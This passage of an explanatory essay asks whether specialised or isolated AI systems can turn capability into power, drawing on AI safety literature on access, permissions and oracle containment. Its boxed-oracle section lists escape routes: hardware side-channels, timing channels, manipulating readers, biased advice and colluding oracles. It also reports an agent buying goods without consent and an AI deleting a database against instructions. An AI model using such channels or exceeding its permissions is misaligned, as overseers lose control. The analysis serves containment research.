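# Can domain-limited AI systems turn their capabilities into real-world power?

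## What does an AI system need besides intelligence to affect the world?

A domain-limited AI system does something very well, often better than any person, but has little influence on the world. Some are limited by their skills, like a chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot write a letter. Others are limited by their connections, like a model that can write letters, computer code and legal briefs but affects almost nothing because it runs on a machine with no network or printer. Such systems interest people who work on AI safety because they might offer much of the benefit of advanced AI with a small part of the danger. Whether they do depends on how easily skill turns into influence over events.

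### Capability and power

Capability means what a system can do under favourable conditions, regardless of what its operators allow it to do or connect it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform with sufficient resources and with people who know how to get the best performance from it. They warn that its abilities in realistic conditions may be very different.

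Philosophers draw a related distinction between a general ability and an ability on a particular occasion, and *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies it to AI. The general claim "Jian can hit a home run" may be true even when the specific claim "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false, for instance because nobody has handed Jian a bat. Most claims about AI capability are general. For example, the claim that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could pass the bar exam doesn't establish what any given copy of GPT-4 was in a position to do.

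Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims for in the world, including against resistance. Large effects that a system doesn't aim for don't count as power. A system that gets results only while nobody objects has only as much power as other people allow it.

Two examples from Sotos (2021), *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, help to distinguish these notions. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs could end civilisation, but it has no goals, so by this definition it has no power. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but with the Soviet security apparatus at his disposal he could kill a million people in peacetime, in 1937 and 1938. In Switzerland he would have had the same capabilities but could not have used them to do this.

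### Central and peripheral systems

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, turns such cases into a general scheme. He calls the part that has some degree of intelligence the *central system*. The things it uses to alter the world are *peripheral systems*: weapons, laboratories, machinery, an army. His model for a central system without peripherals comes from neurology. A patient with locked-in syndrome is awake and thinking but cannot move or speak, because the signals from the brain no longer reach the muscles; doctors also use the term "de-efferented". An intelligence in that condition, however clever and however malicious, cannot affect human lives. (Sotos sets aside the electricity it draws and the waste it produces.)

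Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, partly because they change the physical world. He reasons that they play a part in starting every war, and that Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped set off the American Revolution in 1776. He also points out that the loss of speech is part of what makes a locked-in patient locked in. On this scheme, a domain-limited AI system that only produces text already has an effector, even though it sounds harmless compared with one that drives a robot arm.

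Sotos claims that a mind with no outputs has no effects, which is close to true by definition. His more substantial claim is that the harm a central system can do depends mainly on its peripherals, so even quite ordinary intelligences become extremely dangerous with the right equipment. His obvious example is the people and computers that control nuclear weapons, though nobody calls them superintelligent.

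This seems right as a description of a single moment, but it leaves out that central systems can acquire peripherals over time. Lenin was living in Switzerland in early 1917 with a small party and a supply of pamphlets, and by the end of the year he headed a government in Russia. Sotos partly allows for this, noting that a new superintelligence would begin with only the peripheral systems that already exist but might invent others. His scheme does not settle how much of the world an intelligent system could gain control of from a poor starting position.

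### Too few skills, or too few connections

A *specialised* system lacks skills outside its specialty. Sotos calls such a system a "savant", meaning a computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are examples. In his hypothetical profile of twenty domains, the savant outperforms a human in two, while a superintelligence does so in seventeen. The standard example in the literature is the theorem prover, which searches for formal proofs and outputs only a proof that a separate small program has checked.

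An *isolated* system lacks connections to the outside world, however skilled it is. In the dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, one speaker imagines a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots attached and a single radio downlink for its answers. She argues that people would then be safe even if the computer's goals had been badly designed and it had turned against humanity.

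Isolation is an easier limit to remove than a narrow range of skills. If someone gave the theorem prover an internet connection and a bank account, it would go on proving theorems, because it has no skills for using either. The Moon computer could use its full range of skills as soon as it had the same access. To widen a specialised system, a developer has to train it further or build new parts, whereas an operator can connect an isolated system to a network and give it a password in an afternoon.

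A list of skills that bear on human control makes the contrast more concrete. It comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts. They name seven capabilities that could help a system to slip out of human control:

- acting and planning autonomously;
- deception;
- inferring what people believe and want;
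- knowing facts about itself and its own situation;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- making and maintaining copies of itself.

A theorem prover, as people usually imagine it, has none of these. A system on a sealed computer might have all seven but no chance to use most of them. Some real systems are limited in both ways, such as a protein model on a laboratory machine with no network connection.

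### Oracles, agents and general-purpose models

Three more terms describe kinds of AI system, and they cut across the division between specialised and isolated.

An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Its traditional counterpart is the "genie", which carries out commands. The word "oracle" describes how a system is used, and we can infer little from it about how clever the system is or what its answers contain. In the Moon dialogue, the other side uses this point to argue that an oracle that answers its first question by writing the code for a genie is as useful as a genie and no easier to build safely.

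An *agent* makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective. The term now also implies that the system has tools. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, use tools and interact with its environment by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents.

A *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and can attempt many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The same general-purpose model can serve as an oracle for one customer and as the core of an agent for another, depending on the software around it and what that software connects to. A description of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to what it can affect.

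### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do if people lost control of it. They take these features from the framework of Stix and colleagues, changing some of the terms.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much hangs on the work? | *Criticality*: the importance of the systems or processes with which the AI system interacts | *Deployment context*: the intended use together with the specific environment |
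| Through what can the system act? | *Access*: the resources and channels through which it can affect the world | *Affordances*: the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world available to it |
| What may it do? | *Permissions*: its authorisations to take specific actions | *Permissions*: its authorisations to exercise its capabilities through the affordances it has |

Access and affordances are two names for the same idea. The term "affordances" appears in an earlier causal scheme from Apollo Research, which traces real-world effects back to the system's actual behaviours, then to the affordances available to it, and then to its "absolute" capabilities (the full set of behaviours it could exhibit) and its tendency to exhibit them. Internet connectivity, cloud computing accounts and conversations with users all count as access. Some forms of access let a system gain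 more. Stix and colleagues observe that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges, unlike a system that can only read a weather feed.

The match between criticality and deployment context is looser. Stix and colleagues define a deployment context by both the environment and the AI system's use within it. A system that transliterates old documents for an army shares an environment with one that works inside the army's targeting system, but they call only the targeting system high-stakes. By their definition, a context is high-stakes when malfunctions would have severe results and when complexity and short reaction times make a small failure likely to cascade. Bengio and colleagues, whose examples of criticality are energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms, cover severity but leave speed implicit.

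Access and permissions determine which actions an AI system can take. Criticality magnifies the effects of mistakes as much as those of deliberate actions, so even a system with no aims can have enormous effects from a critical position.

An AI system can have access without permission, or the reverse. For example, it may be technically able to reach and read a social media site but not be authorised to publish there. Another system may be authorised to publish but unable to do so until someone connects it to the site. Permissions also vary enormously in breadth. Permission to run arbitrary code on a machine is formally a single permission, but it covers so many actions that the person in charge may no longer know what the system is doing.

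Writers on AI agents do not always separate skill, access and permission. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists processing payments and making reservations "within authorized limits" among its capabilities. That entry combines a skill (filling in the order correctly), access (the connection to a payment service) and a permission (the limit). Combining them may do no harm in practical risk management, but it obscures how skill becomes power.

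### One model in three deployments

Take a single general-purpose model, able to write persuasively, to program and to plan a purchase. Its internal parameters stay the same throughout.

Suppose an AI system runs on a computer with no network in an archive, where it transcribes old letters for one clerk. It can affect the world only through the screen that the clerk reads. Its programming skill has no effect because nobody runs the code it writes, and it can use its persuasive skill only on the clerk, who has asked for nothing but transcriptions. The system is nearly locked in, though on Sotos's view not completely, because the clerk can read what it writes.

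Now a company offers the model to the public as a chatbot that can only reply. It still cannot spend money or run a program, but Bengio and colleagues class personalised conversation as a form of access in its own right. This access can reach a very large number of people. By their count, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. The skill that reached one reader in the archive now reaches many, some of whom ask for advice about their health, their savings or their vote. The chatbot still lacks other forms of access. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure would have opportunities to set up new computing resources or copy a model's weights elsewhere, but Bengio and colleagues note that a customer service chatbot has no such opportunities.

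In the last deployment, the model is a purchasing agent with a payment card and authority to spend up to a limit. This is the first deployment in which it can change something in the world without a person reading its words and deciding to act on them. The size of the change depends on the spending limit and on the criticality of what the model can affect. A bank's settlement system, for example, is far more critical than a household's grocery shopping.

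Much depends on how such limits work. Stix and colleagues report that a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but Operator bought it, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods. They also describe an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. They treat both incidents as minor and easily contained, and neither is evidence of a system seeking anything for itself.

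Both incidents show that the word "permission" is ambiguous. Stix and colleagues define permissions as authorisations, but they also explain them as what the developers *enable* a system to do. Operator was able to buy things without being authorised to, because it was restricted only by an instruction and a trained habit, and its access was wider than either. A card that the bank declines above a fixed sum, or a database login that can read but not write, restricts a system without relying on its behaviour. When a developer says a model "is not permitted" to do something, it is worth finding out which kind of restriction is in place.

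The three factors describe one deployment at a time and mostly leave out the people involved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effects depend on its users and surrounding safeguards as well as its capability and permitted actions. They add that fairly limited systems can become hard to control when organisations deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

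Users also make it harder to say who holds power. Sotos treats a person working with savant software as a single central system, at least as good as a human at everything and far better in the software's domain. Any peripherals the person commands then belong to the pair. If a general plans a campaign with a specialised program, the program's contribution may be decisive, but by the definition above the general holds the power, because the aims are the general's. The program would have power of its own only if it had aims beyond its answers and some way to steer the general towards them.

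## How closely does power follow intelligence?

A chess program has no aims beyond the board and no means of pursuing any. Many writers on AI risk think that a sufficiently intelligent system with wider aims would find the means. If they are right, a lack of connections is only a temporary obstacle. But power may come mostly from things that intelligence can't supply, such as an office, an army or the trust of many people. In that case, a system could become far more intelligent than anyone without gaining more power than its operators gave it.

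### The argument from human dominance

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes a careful case that intelligence brings power, as background to a longer argument. No other animal has built anything like Tokyo or the Bingham Canyon Mine, and he thinks this is largely because of human minds. People plan, learn, communicate and cooperate in ways that other animals can't, and these abilities, together with inherited culture and technology, let them transform the world.

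The human brain is also nowhere near a hard limit on intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times, a comparison Carlsmith takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Machines might therefore come to plan and learn much better than people, and Carlsmith concludes that building such agents is "playing with fire".

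Carlsmith cites Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, for the wider worry. A popular form of it, which he finds in Bostrom and several others, is that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because of human intelligence rather than strength, so we should hesitate to build something that surpasses us in the same way.

Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive "but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Real power belongs to countries, corporations and other groups equipped with technology. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved.

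He responds to the point about groups by arguing that artificial agents can also form groups and invent technology. But he concedes that the backdrop argument may need machines to take over more of human cognition than his definition of advanced capability requires. This matters for specialised systems because the people who built Tokyo used many abilities together, so the human record is poor evidence of what any one of those abilities would achieve alone.

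The human case is also imperfect evidence about how much power the full set of human mental abilities brings. Human brains have probably changed little over tens of thousands of years, while human control over the environment has grown enormously. Human minds seem to have been necessary for that growth, but they produced little of it for most of human history.

### Stalin, Trevithick and the physicists

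In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence can be defined more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent in that sense. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate better with height, though he offers no figures.

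Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel also thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have given us bad intuitions, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it.

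The Stalin example refutes defining intelligence as "achieving objectives", but Carlsmith excludes that from his definition. He means a loose cluster of abilities like planning, learning and communicating. Much of the dispute is about what the word means. Power follows trivially from intelligence if the word means getting what you want, but if it means what physicists have in abundance, Patel is clearly right that physicists don't run the world. Carlsmith's usage leaves the factual question of how much more control an agent gains from planning, learning and communicating better, given its starting position.

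Presidents' biographies are weaker evidence about how closely power follows intelligence than Patel suggests. One of his readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The office may demand a good deal of intelligence, along with charisma, ambition and a taste for risk, even though it doesn't go to the cleverest candidate. The candidates also all fall within the human range of intelligence, and a weak correlation inside that range is poor evidence about a mind far outside it.

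Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how the nation fares. Patel's explanation is that intelligence benefits other people too, because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise themselves to build semiconductors. Some of the national correlation may arise because prosperity pays for the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. But the idea that much of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to those around them doesn't depend on the size of the correlation.

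Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and their work helped it build a global empire. Trevithick is a good human model for a specialised AI system because his skill changed the balance of power in the world but gave him no power himself, since other people owned the mines, ships and factories. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

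### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to analyse power directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish it from capability and trace human power to tools rather than to the brain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise at deployment, not at development. Many of the limits on AI systems' power therefore "are (and should be) external to those systems", and a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a medical model that doubled its own accuracy would still have no licence to prescribe.

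The words in brackets add a recommendation that the limits should be external to the claim that they are external today, and people may not follow it. In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield real-world power. His critics could agree and still expect people to make the choices that give these systems power.

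The reply *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that people are already choosing to give AI systems more access. It cites the Pentagon's request for unrestricted access to Anthropic's frontier model for "all lawful purposes", and the many people who let AI systems answer their email and text messages without looking. The people who hand over their inboxes show how readily access can widen, but they also fit Kapoor's description of access as something people choose to grant. The Pentagon's request shows only that a powerful institution wanted more access, and Anthropic still had to decide whether to agree.

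Another disagreement is over what counts as human ability when comparing it with AI. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution on the savanna would have pushed human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant the abilities of people who have mastered tools, not the unaided brain. AI is one of those tools, so progress in AI often raises human ability as well. *AI is not normal technology* calls this approximately true by construction, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the person using it.

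Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner became useless around 2013. The conventional description of such a team as an augmented human hides who is choosing the moves. For questions of power, it helps to ask separately who sets the aim, who chooses the means and who can stop the process. In a chess team, the computer may now choose the means while the person still sets the aim and can stop the process.

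Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could turn out false. They think there are few tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess, because in many fields chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans in teams with simple software. In reply, *AI is not normal technology* cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. Language models had passed the median public forecaster and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent, and they would reach parity by mid-2027 if the trend continued in a straight line. Parity would be awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor but would not refute their prediction, which is only that AI will gain no meaningful lead.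 A clear lead over well-equipped teams would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively.

### Copies, social skill and the search for access

One reply to Patel's comparison of individuals with nations is that a developer can run many copies of an AI system, so the system may resemble a population more than a person. One of Patel's readers argues that a lone human on the savanna isn't very powerful but a large group is, and that an AI that can copy itself and transfer its memories is already a group. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly argues that humans became the dominant species through products of collective intelligence such as language and culture. It adds that humans act badly in very large groups, a weakness AI collectives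 might not share.

This reply uses Patel's best evidence against his argument. If national intelligence matters so much because clever people cooperate, then a million cooperating copies might matter a great deal. But a nation also has territory, property, courts and an army, and copying a model produces none of these. Each copy needs computing hardware that somebody owns and pays for. Copying also multiplies only the skills and connections the model already has. A million theorem provers would only prove theorems faster, and a million copies in a sealed chamber on the Moon would still share one radio link.

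A machine may, however, be able to learn social skill. Patel grants that whatever skills and drives Trump has "could be embodied in a digital mind". He doubts that training AI systems on economically valuable tasks like coding, which is how developers currently make them smarter, would produce them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, imagines thousands of cooperating instances of a system that combines a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and nothing in the essay rules this out.

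Still, a system with all of Trump's skills would lack the authority of his office, which tens of millions of voters gave him. It would have to work through people who hold office or persuade institutions to recognise it. Either route would take time and give many people a chance to refuse.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, but argues that intelligence can be used to acquire the rest. It says that powerful people can't raise their own intelligence, so they "hire all the physicists", and that computers will be able to hire both people and other AI systems. The example supports the argument less than it seems to, because when a government hires physicists, people who already have authority and money acquire intelligence, and the physicists remain employees. A stronger example would be a system that starts with only intelligence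 and becomes the employer. That could happen, since talented people without capital do sometimes found companies, but those founders also start with a legal identity and the right to open a bank account.

Some kinds of power may be easier for an AI system to reach than others. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power works through research and information, and narrative power works through media. AI's most obvious power so far is of these two kinds. Epistemic power also adds to the other kinds, because whoever holds the data has an advantage in markets, can influence which evidence reaches policymakers and can supply the information that guides weapons. The paper counts AI itself among the actors that might hold all five kinds. The stricter definition of power used here also requires the holder to have aims,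 and at present the advantage mostly goes to the companies and states that run the systems.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a system has both the skills and the access. How much further would more intelligence take it? Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes to ask in the same way about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task when everything else stays fixed. He lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

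- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments that build on one another have to wait their turn.
- *Need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
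- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments slow things down, as with clinical trials.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit erased.

How much extra intelligence raises output depends on whether it can substitute for other resources. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence applied to a task and *P* the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. If the two are complements, output might be 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*P*), which also starts at 1. Ten times the intelligence then raises output to about 1.8, and no amount of intelligence can raise it to 2 unless *P* grows as well. If the two are perfect substitutes, output might be (*I* + *P*) / 2, which grows without limit as *I* grows. These formulas are only illustrations, and real tasks fall somewhere in between.

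Amodei thinks that in the short run the world looks more like the first formula, but that over time intelligence "routes around" many of the limits. For example, it might help scientists learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator. In the formula, intelligence gradually increases *P*. His evidence that returns to intelligence can be high comes from biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. The delay came mostly from the lack of the idea, not from slow experiments, and Amodei believes that many more such discoveries could be made if someone made the connection.

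In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that Amodei imagines AI systems as very fast top scientists and gives no reason why progress should stop there rather than continue to much smarter minds. Greater intelligence would matter most for the limits that ingenuity can get around, but it would not change others, such as the speed of light.

Amodei's picture can mislead readers about domain-limited systems unless they keep two of its features in mind. First, he assumes access from the start. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" can use the internet, order materials and direct human workers, so the five factors restrict a system that already has what an isolated system lacks. Second, constraints from humans differ from the other factors, because laws bind only those who obey them or can be forced to. Amodei says that an aligned AI,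 one whose aims fit with what people want, would not wish to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one brings us "back to talking about risks". Human constraints therefore limit a system that seeks power against resistance only as far as people can enforce them.

### What chaos rules out

Complexity sets a limit that mathematics can describe more exactly. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, uses the weather as the standard example. Simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages for the place and season.

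Because errors in forecasting a chaotic system grow exponentially, even much better measurement extends the forecast only modestly. If the error grows tenfold every three days, instruments that are ten times more precise extend the forecast by three days, and instruments a million times more precise extend it by only eighteen. Quantum mechanics also forbids perfectly precise measurement, and in a chaotic system even atomic-scale uncertainty grows until it is visible, so no amount of intelligence can recover the lost information. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems better than people can.

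Heninger and Johnson apply the point to manipulation. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. A system that can't predict how a person will respond would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them. They acknowledge that how the whole brain behaves is partly an open question. Chaos in neurons is also only indirect evidence about persuasion, since confidence tricksters do well without predicting anyone's thoughts in detail.

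Readers of the essay objected more generally that intelligent agents mostly steer rather than predict. People build houses that cope with whatever weather comes instead of forecasting it a month ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the part of the table where they can control the next shot. Another reader observed that a system could be far superior to humanity without being omniscient, such as one that matched trillions of bright, diligent people working at a hundred times human speed. Power over others depends on relative advantage, and chaos also limits what opponents can predict.

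The objection refutes any broad claim that chaos makes superintelligence harmless. But steering a chaotic system requires frequent observation and correction, which are forms of access. A skilled pinball player who may touch the flippers only once, at the start of the game, will do hardly better than a beginner. Similarly, an AI system that can send out only a single plan and never learns the result loses much of the benefit of its intelligence in chaotic surroundings, while one with a live connection can keep most of it.

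### Superhuman results and ordinary life

By 2026 there was evidence bearing on some of these arguments. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that machines smarter than people already exist. An AI model had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. But people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected their pay much as before. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

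Smith collects several explanations. Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, suggests that intelligence has an upper bound, so improving it is like making a ball rounder when it is already nearly spherical. Clifford Sosin thinks that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but doesn't produce new facts. Filling gaps works very well in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and less well in the complex systems that make up most of the world.

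The observation is strong evidence against the view that the world would change within days of the first superhuman results. It is less helpful for choosing between the remaining views, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however fast capabilities advance, and Amodei also expects other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first. Daily life is also an imperfect measure of power, since a government could gain a decisive military advantage from AI while its citizens' routines stayed the same.

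Smith still thinks AI could transform the economy even if machines never become much smarter than the best humans. People can buy more cognitive work by building data centres and robots, but they can't quickly produce more people. AI may also discover what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but useful for controlling things. And it could pick up the unwritten know-how of factories. Zeiss, the German firm that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines, relies on many small tricks, spread across its employees, that no one can write down in full. Smith imagines American rare-earth refiners giving their workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, so that an AI can suggest improvements. But the AI could learn from a refinery only after its owner installed the sensors.

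## How much could an isolated system do through a restricted output channel?

In one thought experiment, a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon can affect people only through the answers it sends by radio. In the dialogue that introduced it, Alice and Bob argue about how far the computer's owners would have to restrict those answers before they could stop worrying about its aims.

### Alice's restrictions and Bob's objections

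Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that only the AI's goals restrict it to answering questions, so if the designers get those goals wrong, it may try to do something else. He assumes the AI has some other way to act. Alice removes the other ways by putting the computer in the Moon chamber.

Bob then says that people can't foresee every strategy a much cleverer mind might use. A computer's electrical activity also affects the radio waves leaving the chamber, so the chamber may have more outputs than its builders counted. This would matter only if the AI understood its hardware well enough to control the extra signal and someone or something outside responded to it. Alice adds three layers of simulation around the AI and tells it nothing about the hardware.

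Bob next worries that the AI could manipulate the person who reads its answers. It could do so only if it understood people and its answers were long enough to influence them. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, but Bob replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. That may be true, but the code would be unlikely to reveal who was on duty at the receiver.

Alice now limits the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the timing of a reply also carries information. An AI that can reply at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments can add ten bits to whatever its answer contains. Alice prevents this by fixing the time of the reply.

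Bob doubts that such a short answer could be useful. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better help the world get through the dangers of AI. Bob objects that an AI with bad aims could choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI later on. It could do this even if the chamber doesn't leak, but only if it cares about the distant future, can predict which policy serves its aims, and has its advice followed. Alice's last proposal is to accept only machine-checked proofs, which belongs with theorem provers.

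### What *n* bits can do

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so a message of *n* bits is a choice among *N* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> messages. Suppose a system aims at some particular outcome, and let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the chances of that outcome after each message. If the system picked its message at random, with every message equally likely, the chance of the outcome would be the average:

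*p*<sub>random</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

None of these chances is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, which is *N* times the average. Therefore:

*p*<sub>best</sub> ≤ 2<sup>*n*</sup> × *p*<sub>random</sub>

The proof applies however clever the system is, even if it knows things its readers don't. The inequality holds in each possible state of the world, so it also holds on average when only the system knows which state is the real one.

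With one bit, the best message can at most double the chance of an outcome compared with a random message. With ten bits, it can multiply the chance by at most 1,024, so an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance after a random message has at most about a one-in-a-million chance after the best one. At thirty bits, the multiplier exceeds a billion, so the bound no longer rules out a message that makes that outcome certain.

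Ordinary prose is far beyond that point. An oracle that writes a 500-word answer, picking each word from a list of only 1,000, has 10<sup>1500</sup> possible answers, or about 5,000 bits. The bound then excludes only outcomes so unlikely that nobody would have worried about them. Counting messages therefore can't settle how much a 500-word answer could achieve. That depends on how persuasive or useful a text can be, and there may still be outcomes that no such answer could bring about.

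The baseline for judging an oracle's influence is a random message from the same machine to the same people, not a world without the machine. If a company has promised to carry out whichever of 1,024 business plans its oracle selects, and one of them would bankrupt it, a random ten-bit answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of bankrupting the company, while a hostile oracle would choose the ruinous plan every time.

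Connecting the channel to something more important increases the harm a system could do, even if the number of bits stays the same. The number of bits limits how finely the system can select among outcomes, but how bad the worst outcome can be depends on what people connect the channel to. For example, if one bit determines whether a weapon fires, a random bit fires it half the time and a hostile system fires it every time. The hostile system has only doubled the chance of firing, which is the most the bound allows for one bit.

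The bits in a system's answers add up across questions. Three ten-bit answers total thirty bits, as do thirty daily yes-or-no answers. The bound applies to the whole series, even when each question depends on the previous answers. A limit of one bit per question therefore gives little protection over a year of daily questions, at least if the system can pursue one plan throughout.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

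Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design based on short answers in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that, in the worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward for escaping, and at least one possible output would lead to its release. If the oracle could choose any output, it would choose such an output. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can therefore choose only from a fixed list of answers that its designers believe to be safe.

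For more general questions, they suggest that the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but they don't say how to make this estimate. The bound above could help only if someone could first estimate how often random messages would cause the harm. Length alone is also a poor guide, because "yes" can be harmless in reply to one question and disastrous in reply to another.

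One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples is an oracle that picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1), where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the chosen company's eventual rank, so the best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Picking from a list of 1,024 companies takes only ten bits, but the answer could still move the market, since investors who hear it may bid up the shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

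Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to depend only on the current answer. An oracle that cared about later rewards might give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the designers can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message.

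Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, allows long answers and is meant to remove the motive for manipulation. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and influencing readers earns it no reward.

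Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only for hidden predictions, as intended.

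Their formula also implies that an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5. That single number would have raised the company's profit by three-quarters, even though the oracle was rewarded only for accuracy. Longer answers give an oracle more ways to influence the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with much freedom of phrasing may choose the wording that makes its prediction come true.

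### Measuring influence by its effects

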